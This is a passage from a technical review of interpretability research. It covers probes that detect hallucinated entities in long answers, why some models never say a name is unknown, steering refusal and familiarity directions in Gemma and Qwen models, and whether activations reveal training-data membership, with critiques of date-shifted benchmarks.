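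### Invented names in long answers

Most answers people read are longer than one name. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that scores every token as the model writes. They trained it on long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each one and marked it as supported or not.

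On new answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90. By comparison, semantic entropy, which samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. The better probe caught 72% of the unsupported entities at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. The labels are imperfect. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labeling method found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

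A probe trained on one model also worked on text written by another, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. On that text, the probe must be detecting how the first model processes the finished words, not how the other model recalled a fact while writing them. An invented person or citation may be unfamiliar to both models, which could explain why the probe still works.

Any model would recognize the name "Chicago" in a sentence falsely saying that Obama was born there. Obeso and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that many false statements assert a wrong relation between real things. They label some errors of this kind, such as wrong dates, but don't report separately how well their probe detects them. They also tried stopping the model whenever a token's probe score was too high, but reducing errors substantially this way meant losing about half of the correct answers.

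### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict comes from reading activations at different points and predicting different things:

| Study | What the model has read | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and Geva | A name | Share of questions about it answered correctly |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | A question | Whether the coming answer will be right |
| Cheang and colleagues | An unfinished sentence | Whether the completion is right |
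| *Inside-Out* | A question and a proposed answer | Whether that answer is right |
| Obeso and colleagues | An answer up to the current token | Whether an entity in it has support |

A detector's overall AUROC also depends on the mix of errors, so it can be good even when the detector performs poorly on errors that come with a familiar name. When a detector gives each answer a fixed score, its overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose 16% of errors are associated, as in LLaMA, and a detector reaches 0.69 on those and 0.93 on the rest. Its overall AUROC would be 0.89, about the same as Obeso and colleagues report.

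Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, divided errors differently, by whether any rewording of the question produced the right answer. They tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Methods that use internal signals detected errors better when no rewording helped than when some rewording did. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues if the errors that no rewording fixed mostly involve facts the models lack. But the two ways of dividing errors are not the same, because a strong association can produce the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

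The probe in *Inside-Out* ranks correct answers above wrong ones about the same name, which conflicts with the idea that activations reflect only whether the model is recalling something. Either the probe detects correctness to some degree, or it detects which association is stronger once the model has both answers to compare. A direct test would take the associated errors, give the model the wrong answer and the right one in turn, and check which one the probe scores higher, but neither study did this.

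Detection improves when a method does more than read the activations once. On the scientist questions, Hu and colleagues found that probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.57 to 0.66, while a checker with access to both scientists' profiles reached 0.99. *When the Wrong Key Wins* describes a method that needs no outside evidence. It finds the keyword in the question that most affects the model's choice, removes it, and lets the model answer again. The model often gives the right answer if the keyword had misled it, but tends to become undecided if the keyword had supported a correct answer. On questions where the model knew the relevant facts, this method reached an AUROC of 0.91. Measuring the strength of the associations would not have been enough, because they were about equally strong behind right and wrong answers.

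## Why do some models never say that a name is unknown to them?

Some models answer every question about a name, even when the name was invented for the test. Brzezinka asked the largest model of each of four families about 240 real Polish names and 80 invented ones, requesting a one-sentence reply and sampling five answers per name. The number of refusals was:

| Model | Real names (1,200 answers) | Invented names (400 answers) |
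|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0 | 0 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 533 | 246 |

Brzezinka's probes separated real names from invented ones about equally well in all four models, so a missing familiarity signal can't explain why some of them never say a name is unknown. Those models also had reason to decline, since under a strict judge Qwen3 was mostly right about 7 and PLLuM about 25 of the 240 real names.

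Gemma-4's refusals depended heavily on the type of name. It declined 58% of the time for real athletes, 64% for writers and 52% for musicians, but only 3% for cities. Knowledge of the cities can't explain this, because the test included 60 real cities and Gemma-4 was mostly right about only 13 real names of any type. Brzezinka suggests that the model is cautious about biographies in particular, which is plausible because a false statement about a person can do harm. It may also be easier to guess something about a town, for example that it lies in southern Poland.

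### A signal and a policy

A policy, in this context, is whatever turns information inside the model into a choice between answering and declining. A simple formula shows how a model can have a clear familiarity signal and still never decline:

score for declining = a × unfamiliarity + b

Here a is how strongly the choice depends on unfamiliarity, and b stands for everything else, such as the topic and the wording of the question. Suppose the model declines when the score is above 0, a is 2, and a person's name and a city's name both have an unfamiliarity of 3. If b is −4 for people, the person's score is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 and the model declines. If b is −9 for cities, the city's score is 2 × 3 − 9 = −3 and the model answers, although the city's name is just as unfamiliar.

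A model with a = 0 would ignore the signal. If a were positive but b very negative, the model would also answer every ordinary question, but steering it strongly enough toward "unfamiliar" could make it decline. The zeros for Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 fit both cases, and Brzezinka did not steer those models to find out which applies.

Training probably determines much of whether a model says it doesn't know a name. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, suggest that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while declining scores zero. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess scores 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 on average, so declining is better.

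Kazei compared two small models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B each answered about 16% correctly, but Llama declined 63% of the questions and Qwen 2%. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters also declined about 2%, so size is not the obvious explanation. Llama 3's developers had tested what the model knew and trained it to decline questions that it answered confidently but wrongly. Kazei found no such step described in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. But Gemma 2's training data did include examples that encourage refusals, according to its report, which Ferrando and colleagues quote.

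A model's family doesn't reliably predict whether it will say that a name is unknown to it. In *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that asks about invented things such as animals and medicines, Llama-3.1-405B treated 11% of them as real, while Llama-3.3-70B treated 67% as real. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, Qwen 2.5 hallucinated in only 9% of cases. The newer Qwen3 never declined to answer about Polish names, but the language and the questions were different, so this need not be a change between generations.

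*PhantomBench* also found that models which often decline to answer about invented concepts tend to decline relatively often about real ones, so some of the difference between models is in b, the formula's term for general caution, rather than in a. Models' answers also depend on how the question is asked. On average, models made up a meaning for an invented concept 33% of the time, but when asked directly whether it existed, they wrongly said yes only 16% of the time. Li and Shi also found differences among the 36 models they asked about people. Some often replied that a person was unknown, while others always produced a confident biography.

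### Training a model to use the signal

Yang and colleagues show that training can connect an existing signal to refusals. They ask a model each question ten times and call the question known if at least seven answers are right, and unknown if at least seven are wrong. They record the activations at the last token of each question in one layer, average them for each group, and compute a target for every unknown question:

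target = activation + α × (average for unknown − average for known)

For known questions, they reverse the difference. They then train that single layer to produce the targets itself, which builds the steering into the weights. The training reduced the share of unknown questions that the model tried to answer by roughly 30 to 40%. With 640 training examples, the method did at least as well as standard fine-tuning methods did with 12,800.

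Refusals on questions the model could answer hardly changed, going from 7.9% to 7.3% on a set of trivia questions and from 18.2% to 19.9% on PopQA, where accuracy on known questions also fell from 91% to 85%. But the model was already declining some questions before the training, so the method strengthened an existing behavior. It might not work as well on a model like Bielik, which never declined in Brzezinka's test.

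### Steering Gemma-4 both ways

Gemma-4 was the only one of the four models with refusals to study, so Brzezinka used it to test whether a familiarity direction affects them. The names were the 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes of the first Bielik study. Brzezinka averaged the activations for the famous athletes at the end of the question in layer 30, and subtracted the average for the obscure and invented ones. Brzezinka then added or subtracted this direction in that layer, at every token position, while the model wrote its answer:

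| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Steered toward "familiar" | Steered toward "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

The combined refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies for all of them. The changes grew steadily with the strength of the added vector. The strengths were modest compared with those in the Gemma 2 experiments. Brzezinka's formula for the dose implies that the added vector was about 0.13 times as long as the residual stream vector when refusals disappeared, and 0.39 times as long when they reached 100%.

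Three random directions of the same length never produced a refusal. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, they made every output unusable, such as repetitive or jumbled text. This shows that not every disturbance of that size makes Gemma-4 decline. It is a weak test of whether familiarity specifically causes the refusals, because a model that produces gibberish can't produce a coherent refusal. A better comparison would use another meaningful direction that leaves the text fluent.

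The experiment covers one model and one type of name, and Brzezinka tested the steering only on the athletes used to build the direction. The direction doesn't seem to depend on those particular athletes, because a version built from some of them separated the others about as well as it separated the ones used to build it (AUROC 0.80 in both cases). But the direction contrasts famous athletes with everyone else, so it may represent popularity as well as familiarity.

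Pushing at every position also affects the model while it writes its answer, so the result doesn't show that the signal at the end of the question normally causes the refusal. Unsteered answers give some evidence that it plays a part. In those answers, Gemma-4 declined questions about seven of the famous athletes, and a measure of familiarity distinguished these seven from the other 35 with an AUROC of 0.955. (The steering test, in which the model always chose the most likely next token, started from ten refusals.) Among the obscure and invented athletes, familiarity in the middle layers hardly predicted which ones the model would decline, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Activations in the late layers predicted this with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98.

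Brzezinka therefore computed a separate refusal direction in layer 44 from the difference between questions the model declined and questions it answered. Pushing the model away from refusal along this direction cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 36%. Pushing it toward refusal added only 5 to 7 percentage points, and had no effect for famous athletes. Familiarity may contribute to the decision in the middle layers, and later layers may combine it with other factors.

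### Perfect detection and weak control

Galeone and colleagues had much less success with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which made up answers about most invented things even though a probe detected those things perfectly. They asked whether the same direction both detects an invented thing and makes the model decline to answer.

They built the refusal direction from the table that converts the model's final vector into words. They averaged the table's vectors for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", then subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built a detection direction in the same way, subtracting the average for five confident openings, such as "Paris", from the average for five cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". They then compared the two directions using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine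 was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Another detection direction, built from average activations, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

A cosine of 0.12 is less informative than it looks, because the word lists overlap. "I" counts positively in both directions, "The" negatively in both, and "It" positively in one and negatively in the other. If the vectors of all these words were equally long and unrelated to each other, the overlap alone would produce a cosine of

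(1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and took this consistency as a sign of a general pattern. But they used the same lists for every model, which may account for much of the consistency.

Two directions at a wide angle to each other can also have the same effect. Kazei found two directions in Qwen3-1.7B that are 81 degrees apart, and both make the model start its answer like a refusal. Galeone and colleagues themselves conclude that the angle doesn't predict whether steering will work. Llama 3.2 1B has nearly the same angle as Gemma, but it declined to answer about every invented thing in their test.

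Their interventions are better evidence of a gap between detection and control:

| Change to Gemma 2 2B | Result |
|---|---|
| Amplifying an SAE feature for unrecognized names up to 50 times | No more refusals |
| Switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separate invented from real | No change |
| Adding the detection direction from average activations | Fewer refusals |
| Adding the detection direction from the word lists | Made-up answers about invented things fell from about 70% to 40% |

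The SAE feature in layer 22 is active on 88% of the invented things and none of the real ones, so it detects invented things very well. In the table, only the direction made from words like "Unfortunately" increased caution. Adding that direction directly raises the scores of those words, so we can learn little about familiarity from its success.

Galeone and colleagues then rotated this direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On a new set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for things with obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Only one of 55 questions about real things drew a false refusal. But they didn't report how the unrotated direction did on this set. On an earlier set of 20 invented things, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one produced 18, so the rotation may have contributed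 little.

### Why similar experiments gave different results

Ferrando and colleagues made the same Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question with an SAE feature for unknown entities, which makes the failure of the feature in layer 22 surprising. The experiments differ in several ways:

| Experiment | Layer | Size of the push | Where the push was applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues, unknown-entity feature | 15 of 26 | About twice the length of the residual stream vector | Last token of the name and end of the user's message |
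| Galeone and colleagues, unrecognized-name feature | 22 of 26 | Up to 50 times the feature's own activation | During generation |
| Brzezinka, average difference in Gemma-4 | 30 | Up to about 0.4 times the length of the vector | Every position |

The layer in which the push is applied is a promising explanation for why some models never say that a name is unknown to them. A push in layer 15 can reduce how much the fact-copying heads in layers 18 and 20 read from the name. A push in layer 22 comes too late to affect those heads, and it leaves only a few layers in which the model could turn the signal into a refusal.

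The features may also have different roles. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes between features that respond to a concept in the input and features that promote it in the output. Features with a strong effect on the output worked much better for steering than those that mainly matched the input. The feature in layer 22 could be one that mainly matches the input. However, Ferrando and colleagues also chose their features by which names activated them, and those features did steer the model.

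Whether the intervention was strong enough is harder to judge. Amplifying a feature does nothing where its activation is zero, as it is for 12% of the invented things, whereas adding a fixed vector works on every question. But by Che and Li's measurements, Ferrando and colleagues steered with roughly 20 times the usual value of their own feature, so amplifying by a factor of 50 is not obviously too weak. The number of positions where the feature is raised probably matters too, because Che and Li got a much smaller effect when they raised it only at the name.

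The two average-difference directions had opposite effects, possibly because they were computed from different kinds of questions. Within a domain, Brzezinka's questions were identical except for the name. Galeone and colleagues compared questions about invented things with different questions about real ones, and report that their direction partly reflects how the prompts were built. Adding that direction could therefore change more than familiarity. The two groups also used different models, and neither tried the other's direction. Adding one feature at the same strength at different layers and positions in a single model would separate these explanations.

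### Refusals that depend on the date

Qwen3-1.7B does decline some questions, but unfamiliar names don't seem to be the main trigger. Kazei asked it 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema and sorted them by whether the answer dated from before or after the model's knowledge cutoff:

| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 |
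| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

The model gave 156 wrong answers about the earlier period without declining once. Nearly every question about the later period includes a year, and most refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Some refusals concern very familiar names. For example, the model declined to say which album Taylor Swift released on April 19, 2024, though its training data surely contains a great deal about her. Other replies counted as refusals are false, such as the statement that the United States had no attorney general in February 2025.

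Kazei concludes that the date triggers the refusals. The evidence suggests this, but most of the later questions were written to elicit refusals, and the test had no invented names without a date. Brzezinka tested that missing case with Qwen3 14B, which never declined to answer about an invented name when the question contained no date. But Qwen3 14B is a larger model and the questions were in Polish, so the result only partly fills the gap.

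### What the question alone gives away

A probe might predict such refusals just by detecting the date, so Kazei compares it with four classifiers based only on the question. The first uses the words and word pairs in the question, giving more weight to rare ones. The second uses simple measurements such as the length of the question, the year it mentions and the number of capitalized words. The third adds the topic to those measurements, and the fourth adds both the topic and the expected difficulty.

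Each classifier had to predict whether a question that the model failed to answer correctly would end in a refusal or a wrong answer:

| Basis of the prediction | All failed questions | Only those after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 73.2% | 62.6% |
| Words in the question | 82.0% | 77.4% |
| Length, year and similar measurements | 80.3% | 74.1% |
| The same, plus the topic | 80.5% | 73.0% |
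| The same, plus the topic and difficulty | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Probe on the activations | 89.4% | 87.0% |

On all failed questions, the probe seems to beat always guessing the more common outcome by 16 percentage points, but more than half of that gain can be achieved from the words alone. The second column compares refusals only with wrong answers about the same period, where the probe beats the best text classifier by 9.6 points. So the cutoff doesn't fully determine which questions the model declines, and the model's activations hold further information about the outcome.

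The size of this advantage is uncertain. Similar questions from the same template could appear in both the training and the test data, and a better text classifier might do as well as the probe. When an AI research tool with web search relabeled the answers, the probe's lead over the word classifier on all failed questions fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points.

The probe also seems to detect the words the model is about to produce rather than familiarity. Kazei ran the probe's direction through the model's output table to see which words that direction promotes. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", the word that begins most of the refusals.

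### Changing the opening words

Steering along this direction mostly changed how the answer began. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed the residual stream toward refusal once, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its first word:

| Push, relative to the length of the residual stream vector | Answers that open like a refusal | Answers that are refusals |
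|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

Asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the model first named Luis Llosa. After the push, its answer opened like a refusal, with "As of 2024", and then gave a different made-up name, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

Kazei got about the same result without changing the activations. Forcing the answer to start with "As" turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals, and forcing it to start with "No" turned 27%. The test had only 30 questions, so we can't distinguish these rates from the 30% that steering achieved. This suggests that the direction works by selecting the first word, and the model then continues the sentence as it normally would.

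Pushing the other way made the model attempt questions it had declined, but most of its attempts were wrong. The largest push turned 77% of the refusals into wrong answers. The model therefore had little usable knowledge about these questions, as one would expect for events after the cutoff. Pushing this way had almost no effect on questions the model had originally answered correctly.

The same method had a larger effect on complete answers in Gemma 2 2B, where Kazei applied the push in layer 19. A push 0.9 times as long as the residual stream vector turned 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for random directions at similar or smaller strengths. A push about six times as long as the vector turned 87% into refusals. These results make it less likely that Gemma 2 2B can't act on a direction added to its activations, although Kazei's direction separates refusals from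 wrong answers, not familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

### What a refusal reveals about familiarity

How much a refusal tells an observer depends on how often the model declines in each case:

odds after a refusal = odds before × (refusal rate for invented names / refusal rate for real names)

In Brzezinka's test, Gemma-4 declined 61.5% of the questions about invented names and 44.4% of those about real ones, so a refusal multiplies the odds that a name is invented by only 1.4. If half of the names are invented, a refusal raises the chance from 50% to 58%. A refusal is stronger evidence that an athlete isn't famous. Gemma-4 declined 73% of the questions about obscure or invented athletes and 24% of those about famous ones, a ratio of about 3, which would raise an even chance that an athlete isn't famous to 75%. It declined more often for obscure athletes than for invented ones, though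 the samples are too small to be sure of the difference.

These ratios apply only to the questions Brzezinka asked. Gemma-4 almost never declined to answer questions about cities, so when it describes a town, that is hardly evidence that the town was in its training data. A refusal from Qwen3-1.7B is better evidence that the question contains a recent date than that the name is unfamiliar to the model.

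Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 14B never declined to answer, so an answer from one of them is no evidence that the name is familiar to it. Testing for familiarity requires looking at the model's activations or checking whether its answer is correct.

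## Can activations show whether a particular text was in the training data?

A model's familiarity with the names of a novel's characters can't show whether the novel was in its training data, because reviews and fan pages use the same names. Since 2024, several groups have tried to distinguish texts that were in the training data (members) from texts that weren't (non-members) by looking inside the model, mostly with probes like those used on names. They often report AUROCs above 0.9, but most of these high figures come from tests in which members and non-members also differ in some other way, such as their dates.

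### Scoring a text by how well the model predicts it

Older methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a text. Training lowers the model's loss on its training texts, so a low loss is some evidence of membership:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, given the tokens before it. Suppose a sentence has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.01. Its loss, using natural logarithms, is 1.41, mostly from the last token. If training on the sentence had raised the last probability to 0.2, the loss would be 0.66. A method called Min-K% therefore averages only the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens, for example the lowest 20%. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable words, and a text from the training data contains fewer.

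Some texts, such as copyright notices, are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. Some membership scores try to correct for this by adjusting the model's loss on a text for the text's compressed size, or by comparing it with a second model's loss.

These scores do poorly on texts from a model's main training run. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that they barely beat guessing. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) found that even stronger attacks stay below an AUROC of 0.7 in practical settings. One reason is that training uses most texts only a few times at most, among a vast number of others. Another is that many phrases in texts left out of the training data also occur in texts that were included.

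Activations might reveal more than the loss does. The loss is one number per token, computed from the model's output, while every layer produces thousands. Earlier layers could hold a trace of the text that never reaches the output, just as activations in some of Brzezinka's models separated real names from invented ones even though those models never declined to answer. But training adjusts the parameters specifically to improve the output probabilities, so one would expect an effect to appear first in the loss. Reading activations also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use these methods on closed models.

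### Where the labeled examples come from

A probe learns from examples, so the researcher must already know some members and some non-members. Most developers don't publish their training data. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, solved this by creating members of their own:

1. They collected texts that the model can't have seen, either because they appeared after its release or because ChatGPT wrote them for the purpose.
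2. They labeled a random half as members and fine-tuned a copy of the model on that half.
3. They gave all the texts to the copy, each followed by a question about whether it was correct, and recorded the activations at the last token.
4. They fitted a linear probe that separates the two halves.
5. They applied this probe to the original model's activations on the texts they wanted to test.

The random labels strengthen this design because they split texts from the same source, so the probe could not learn to tell old texts from new ones. But fine-tuning on a small set of texts probably leaves a much stronger trace than ordinary training does, and a probe trained on the altered copy has to work on the original model.

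The method carried over only partly. On WikiMIA, a set of short Wikipedia passages, it reached an AUROC of about 0.70. Liu and colleagues also built ArxivMIA from 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers, on which it reached 0.67 for computer science and 0.57 for mathematics. In both sets the members are older than the non-members, which may partly explain even these modest results.

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared BBC headlines from 2020, which Llama-2-7B had very probably seen, with headlines from 2024, after the model's release. They put each headline into the same request for more details about the news, then trained a small network to tell the two groups apart from the activations at the last token. The network classified 80% of the headlines correctly. Ji and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states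 indicate whether the query was in its training data.

### What else differs between old and new headlines

The 80% shows that activations differ between the two groups of headlines, but the difference may come from their topics. Many headlines from 2020 concern lockdowns, and a BBC headline that names the prime minister is more likely to be from 2020 if it names Boris Johnson and from 2024 if it names Rishi Sunak. Activations represent what a headline is about, so a probe can learn that lockdowns go with the label "seen" without detecting any memory of a particular headline.

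This problem, called distribution shift, occurs when members and non-members differ in a way that reveals which texts are members, without using the model's memory. Ji and colleagues tried to reduce it by matching the groups on length and on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a sentence's meaning. Matching makes the groups similar overall, but individual names and events can still reveal whether a headline is a member.

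If the probe detects that the model has information about the events of 2020 but not those of 2024, it would be detecting real familiarity with events rather than headlines. It would also label as "seen" a headline that a BBC editor wrote in 2020 but never published.

One way to check for distribution shift is to leave the model out altogether. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this for eight published test sets. Their "blind" classifiers use only the text, for example by counting words or looking for dates. On all eight sets they did better than the best result that anyone had reported at the time with access to the model. Three examples:

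| Test set | Measure | Best attack using the model | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found, with 5% false alarms | 43% | 95% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Gutenberg | Members found, with 1% false alarms | 19% | 55% |

In WikiMIA, members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and non-members from pages about events since the start of 2023. A rule that only checks whether the latest date in a passage is before 2023 found 52% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members.

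Choosing texts that are closer in time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One test set compares papers posted on arXiv in February 2023 (members) with papers from March 2023 (non-members). The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a formatting command for a conference with a deadline that month, so these terms identify non-members. Members were harder to identify. With 1% false alarms, the blind rule found only 2.7% of them, which was still slightly more than the 2.5% found by the best attack.

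Members and non-members can differ in other ways too. The researchers who built one set of image captions carefully matched the two groups on average, but Das and colleagues still found single characters, including Russian letters, that were much more common in one group.

They conclude that results on such sets provide no evidence about whether a model gives away its training data. A blind classifier shows that a probe could have reached the same score without relying on the model's memory, so the score is no evidence of membership, even if the probe does use memory.

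### LUMIA on two kinds of test set

In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) used the same method on datasets whose members and non-members differ in date and on datasets without that difference. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a text and trained a small network to predict membership from the average. They reported the layer with the highest AUROC. Their text models were Pythia and GPT-Neo, which were trained on a large public collection called the Pile.

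These are some of the results where members and non-members differ in date or in how researchers collected them:

| Test set | Text alone | LUMIA |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.987 | 0.99 |
| Gutenberg | 0.964 | 0.98 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | 0.799 | 0.93 |
| Temporal arXiv | 0.756 | 0.86 |

On WikiMIA, the probe does barely better than classifiers that use only the text. On the last two sets it does much better, which could mean it detects membership. But Das and colleagues deliberately kept their text classifiers simple. A language model's activations describe a text in far more detail than word counts do, so the probe may just be better at detecting when a text was written.

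Duan and colleagues built a fairer set called MIMIR. Its non-members come from a random part of the Pile that the Pile's creators kept out of training, so members and non-members share the same sources and period. Some held-out texts are still nearly identical to training texts, so Duan and colleagues removed non-members that share too many runs of words with the training data. The lightest filter allows up to 80% of a text's overlapping 13-word runs to occur in the training data, and the strictest allows only 20% of its seven-word runs.

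Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues tested a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on both versions. The table compares LUMIA with the plain loss:

| Source | LUMIA, light filter | Loss, light filter | LUMIA, strict filter | Loss, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| PubMed | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Web pages (Pile CC) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| arXiv | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
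| GitHub | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

With the light filter, the method that reached 0.99 on WikiMIA scored between 0.57 and 0.60 on the first four sources. On Wikipedia, comparing the model's loss with a second model's scored 0.578, slightly better than the probe. Results with GPT-Neo were similar.

Even these small effects may be overestimates. Each test used about 200 members and 200 non-members. With so few texts, a probe that has learned nothing typically scores about 0.03 above or below 0.5 in a single run. Averaging three runs reduces this noise, but reporting only the best of several dozen layers inflates the score.

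GitHub is an exception, perhaps partly because of the filter. Code contains a lot of repeated material, such as license notices, and GitHub non-members share more than 73% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, compared with 30 to 40% for most sources. Even the light filter may therefore remove many of the most repetitive non-members while keeping equally repetitive members. The probe could then learn to treat repetition as a sign of membership. The loss would also separate members from non-members more easily, because repetitive code is easy to predict.

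The strict filter probably has this effect on every source. On PubMed, LUMIA's AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.98, although the model's memory is the same in both tests. The filter removes non-members that the model had partly seen, so some of the improvement would be genuine. But it also leaves unusual non-members, and a probe can learn to recognize unusual texts.

### A model trained on neither set

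A more decisive control is to repeat the procedure on a second model that was trained on neither the members nor the non-members. The researcher keeps the same texts and labels but trains a new probe on the second model's activations. If this probe separates the two groups as well as the first probe did, the difference must lie in the texts. If its AUROC is 0.5 while the first probe's is high, the first model's training on the members is a much better explanation.

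Suppose a probe reaches 0.85 on the model in question and 0.80 on the control model. Only the difference of 0.05 would be evidence of membership, and only if it exceeded the variation between runs. The control model should be about as capable as the first, since a much weaker model might not capture differences in topic or style that the first represents well. A blind word count is a weaker control because it extracts less from a text than a language model can.

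A comparison by Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, comes close to this control, although the paper does not present it that way. Their method, memTrace, summarizes how a text passes through the model. One of its measurements is how far the vector at a token moves from one layer to the next:

movement = ‖h(next layer) − h(this layer)‖

Others measure how confident the model's predictions are in each layer and how widely its attention spreads over the text. A random forest then combines the measurements to predict membership. Makhija and colleagues tested it on WikiMIA and BookMIA, where dates separate the groups, and on MIMIR with the light filter. The MIMIR results include:

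| Source | Pythia 70M | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| PubMed | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Hacker News | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| GitHub | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Pythia and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile. Makhija and colleagues describe LLaMA's training data only as a varied collection of public texts. If LLaMA was not trained on the Pile's members in particular, memTrace should score near 0.5 on it, but it scores as high as on the other models. This suggests that much of what memTrace detects is unrelated to membership.

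LLaMA is an imperfect control because its training data may have included some of the same texts from other sources. But if that data included a full copy of Wikipedia, for instance, it would have contained both members and non-members, and memTrace still shouldn't be able to separate them.

The results for the smallest Pythia model are a similar reason for doubt. It has only 70 million parameters and should memorize far less than a model about a hundred times its size, yet the two score almost the same on Hacker News. On Wikipedia and PubMed, however, the score rises sharply between the models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, then changes little.

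These results are also hard to reconcile with LUMIA's. With the same light filter on Wikipedia, LUMIA reached 0.57 and memTrace 0.89. Makhija and colleagues argue that membership shows in how representations change across layers, which LUMIA's averages would partly miss. The difference could also come from padding, because Makhija and colleagues processed texts in batches of 32 and padded them to equal length. If a batch contained only members or only non-members, the amount of padding could reveal the label. Processing one text at a time would rule this out.

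Makhija and colleagues also applied the trained classifier to texts in which another model had replaced about 15% of the words. For Wikipedia and a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the classifier labeled only 14.6% of the reworded members as members. They take this as a sign that it responds to the exact text. However, 91% of the reworded texts it labeled as members were versions of real members. If the test had equal numbers of members and non-members, the classifier flagged reworded members about ten times as often as reworded non-members, although the Pythia model had not been trained on either set of reworded texts. The classifier may be detecting the unchanged words, or a difference between the groups that survives rewording.

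### Attention patterns

In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) base their method entirely on attention. They measure how much each head's attention pattern changes from one layer to the next, and how the patterns change when they drop tokens, replace them or put an unrelated text in front. They then train a small network to predict membership from these measurements.

AttenMIA reached up to 0.997 on WikiMIA, where text alone does almost as well. The better test is MIMIR, which has no difference in dates:

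| Source | AttenMIA, three Pythia models |
|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile CC) | 0.66–0.71 |
| Hacker News | 0.70–0.72 |
| Wikipedia | 0.73–0.74 |
| arXiv | 0.93–0.94 |
| PubMed | 0.95–0.97 |
| GitHub | 0.99–1.00 |

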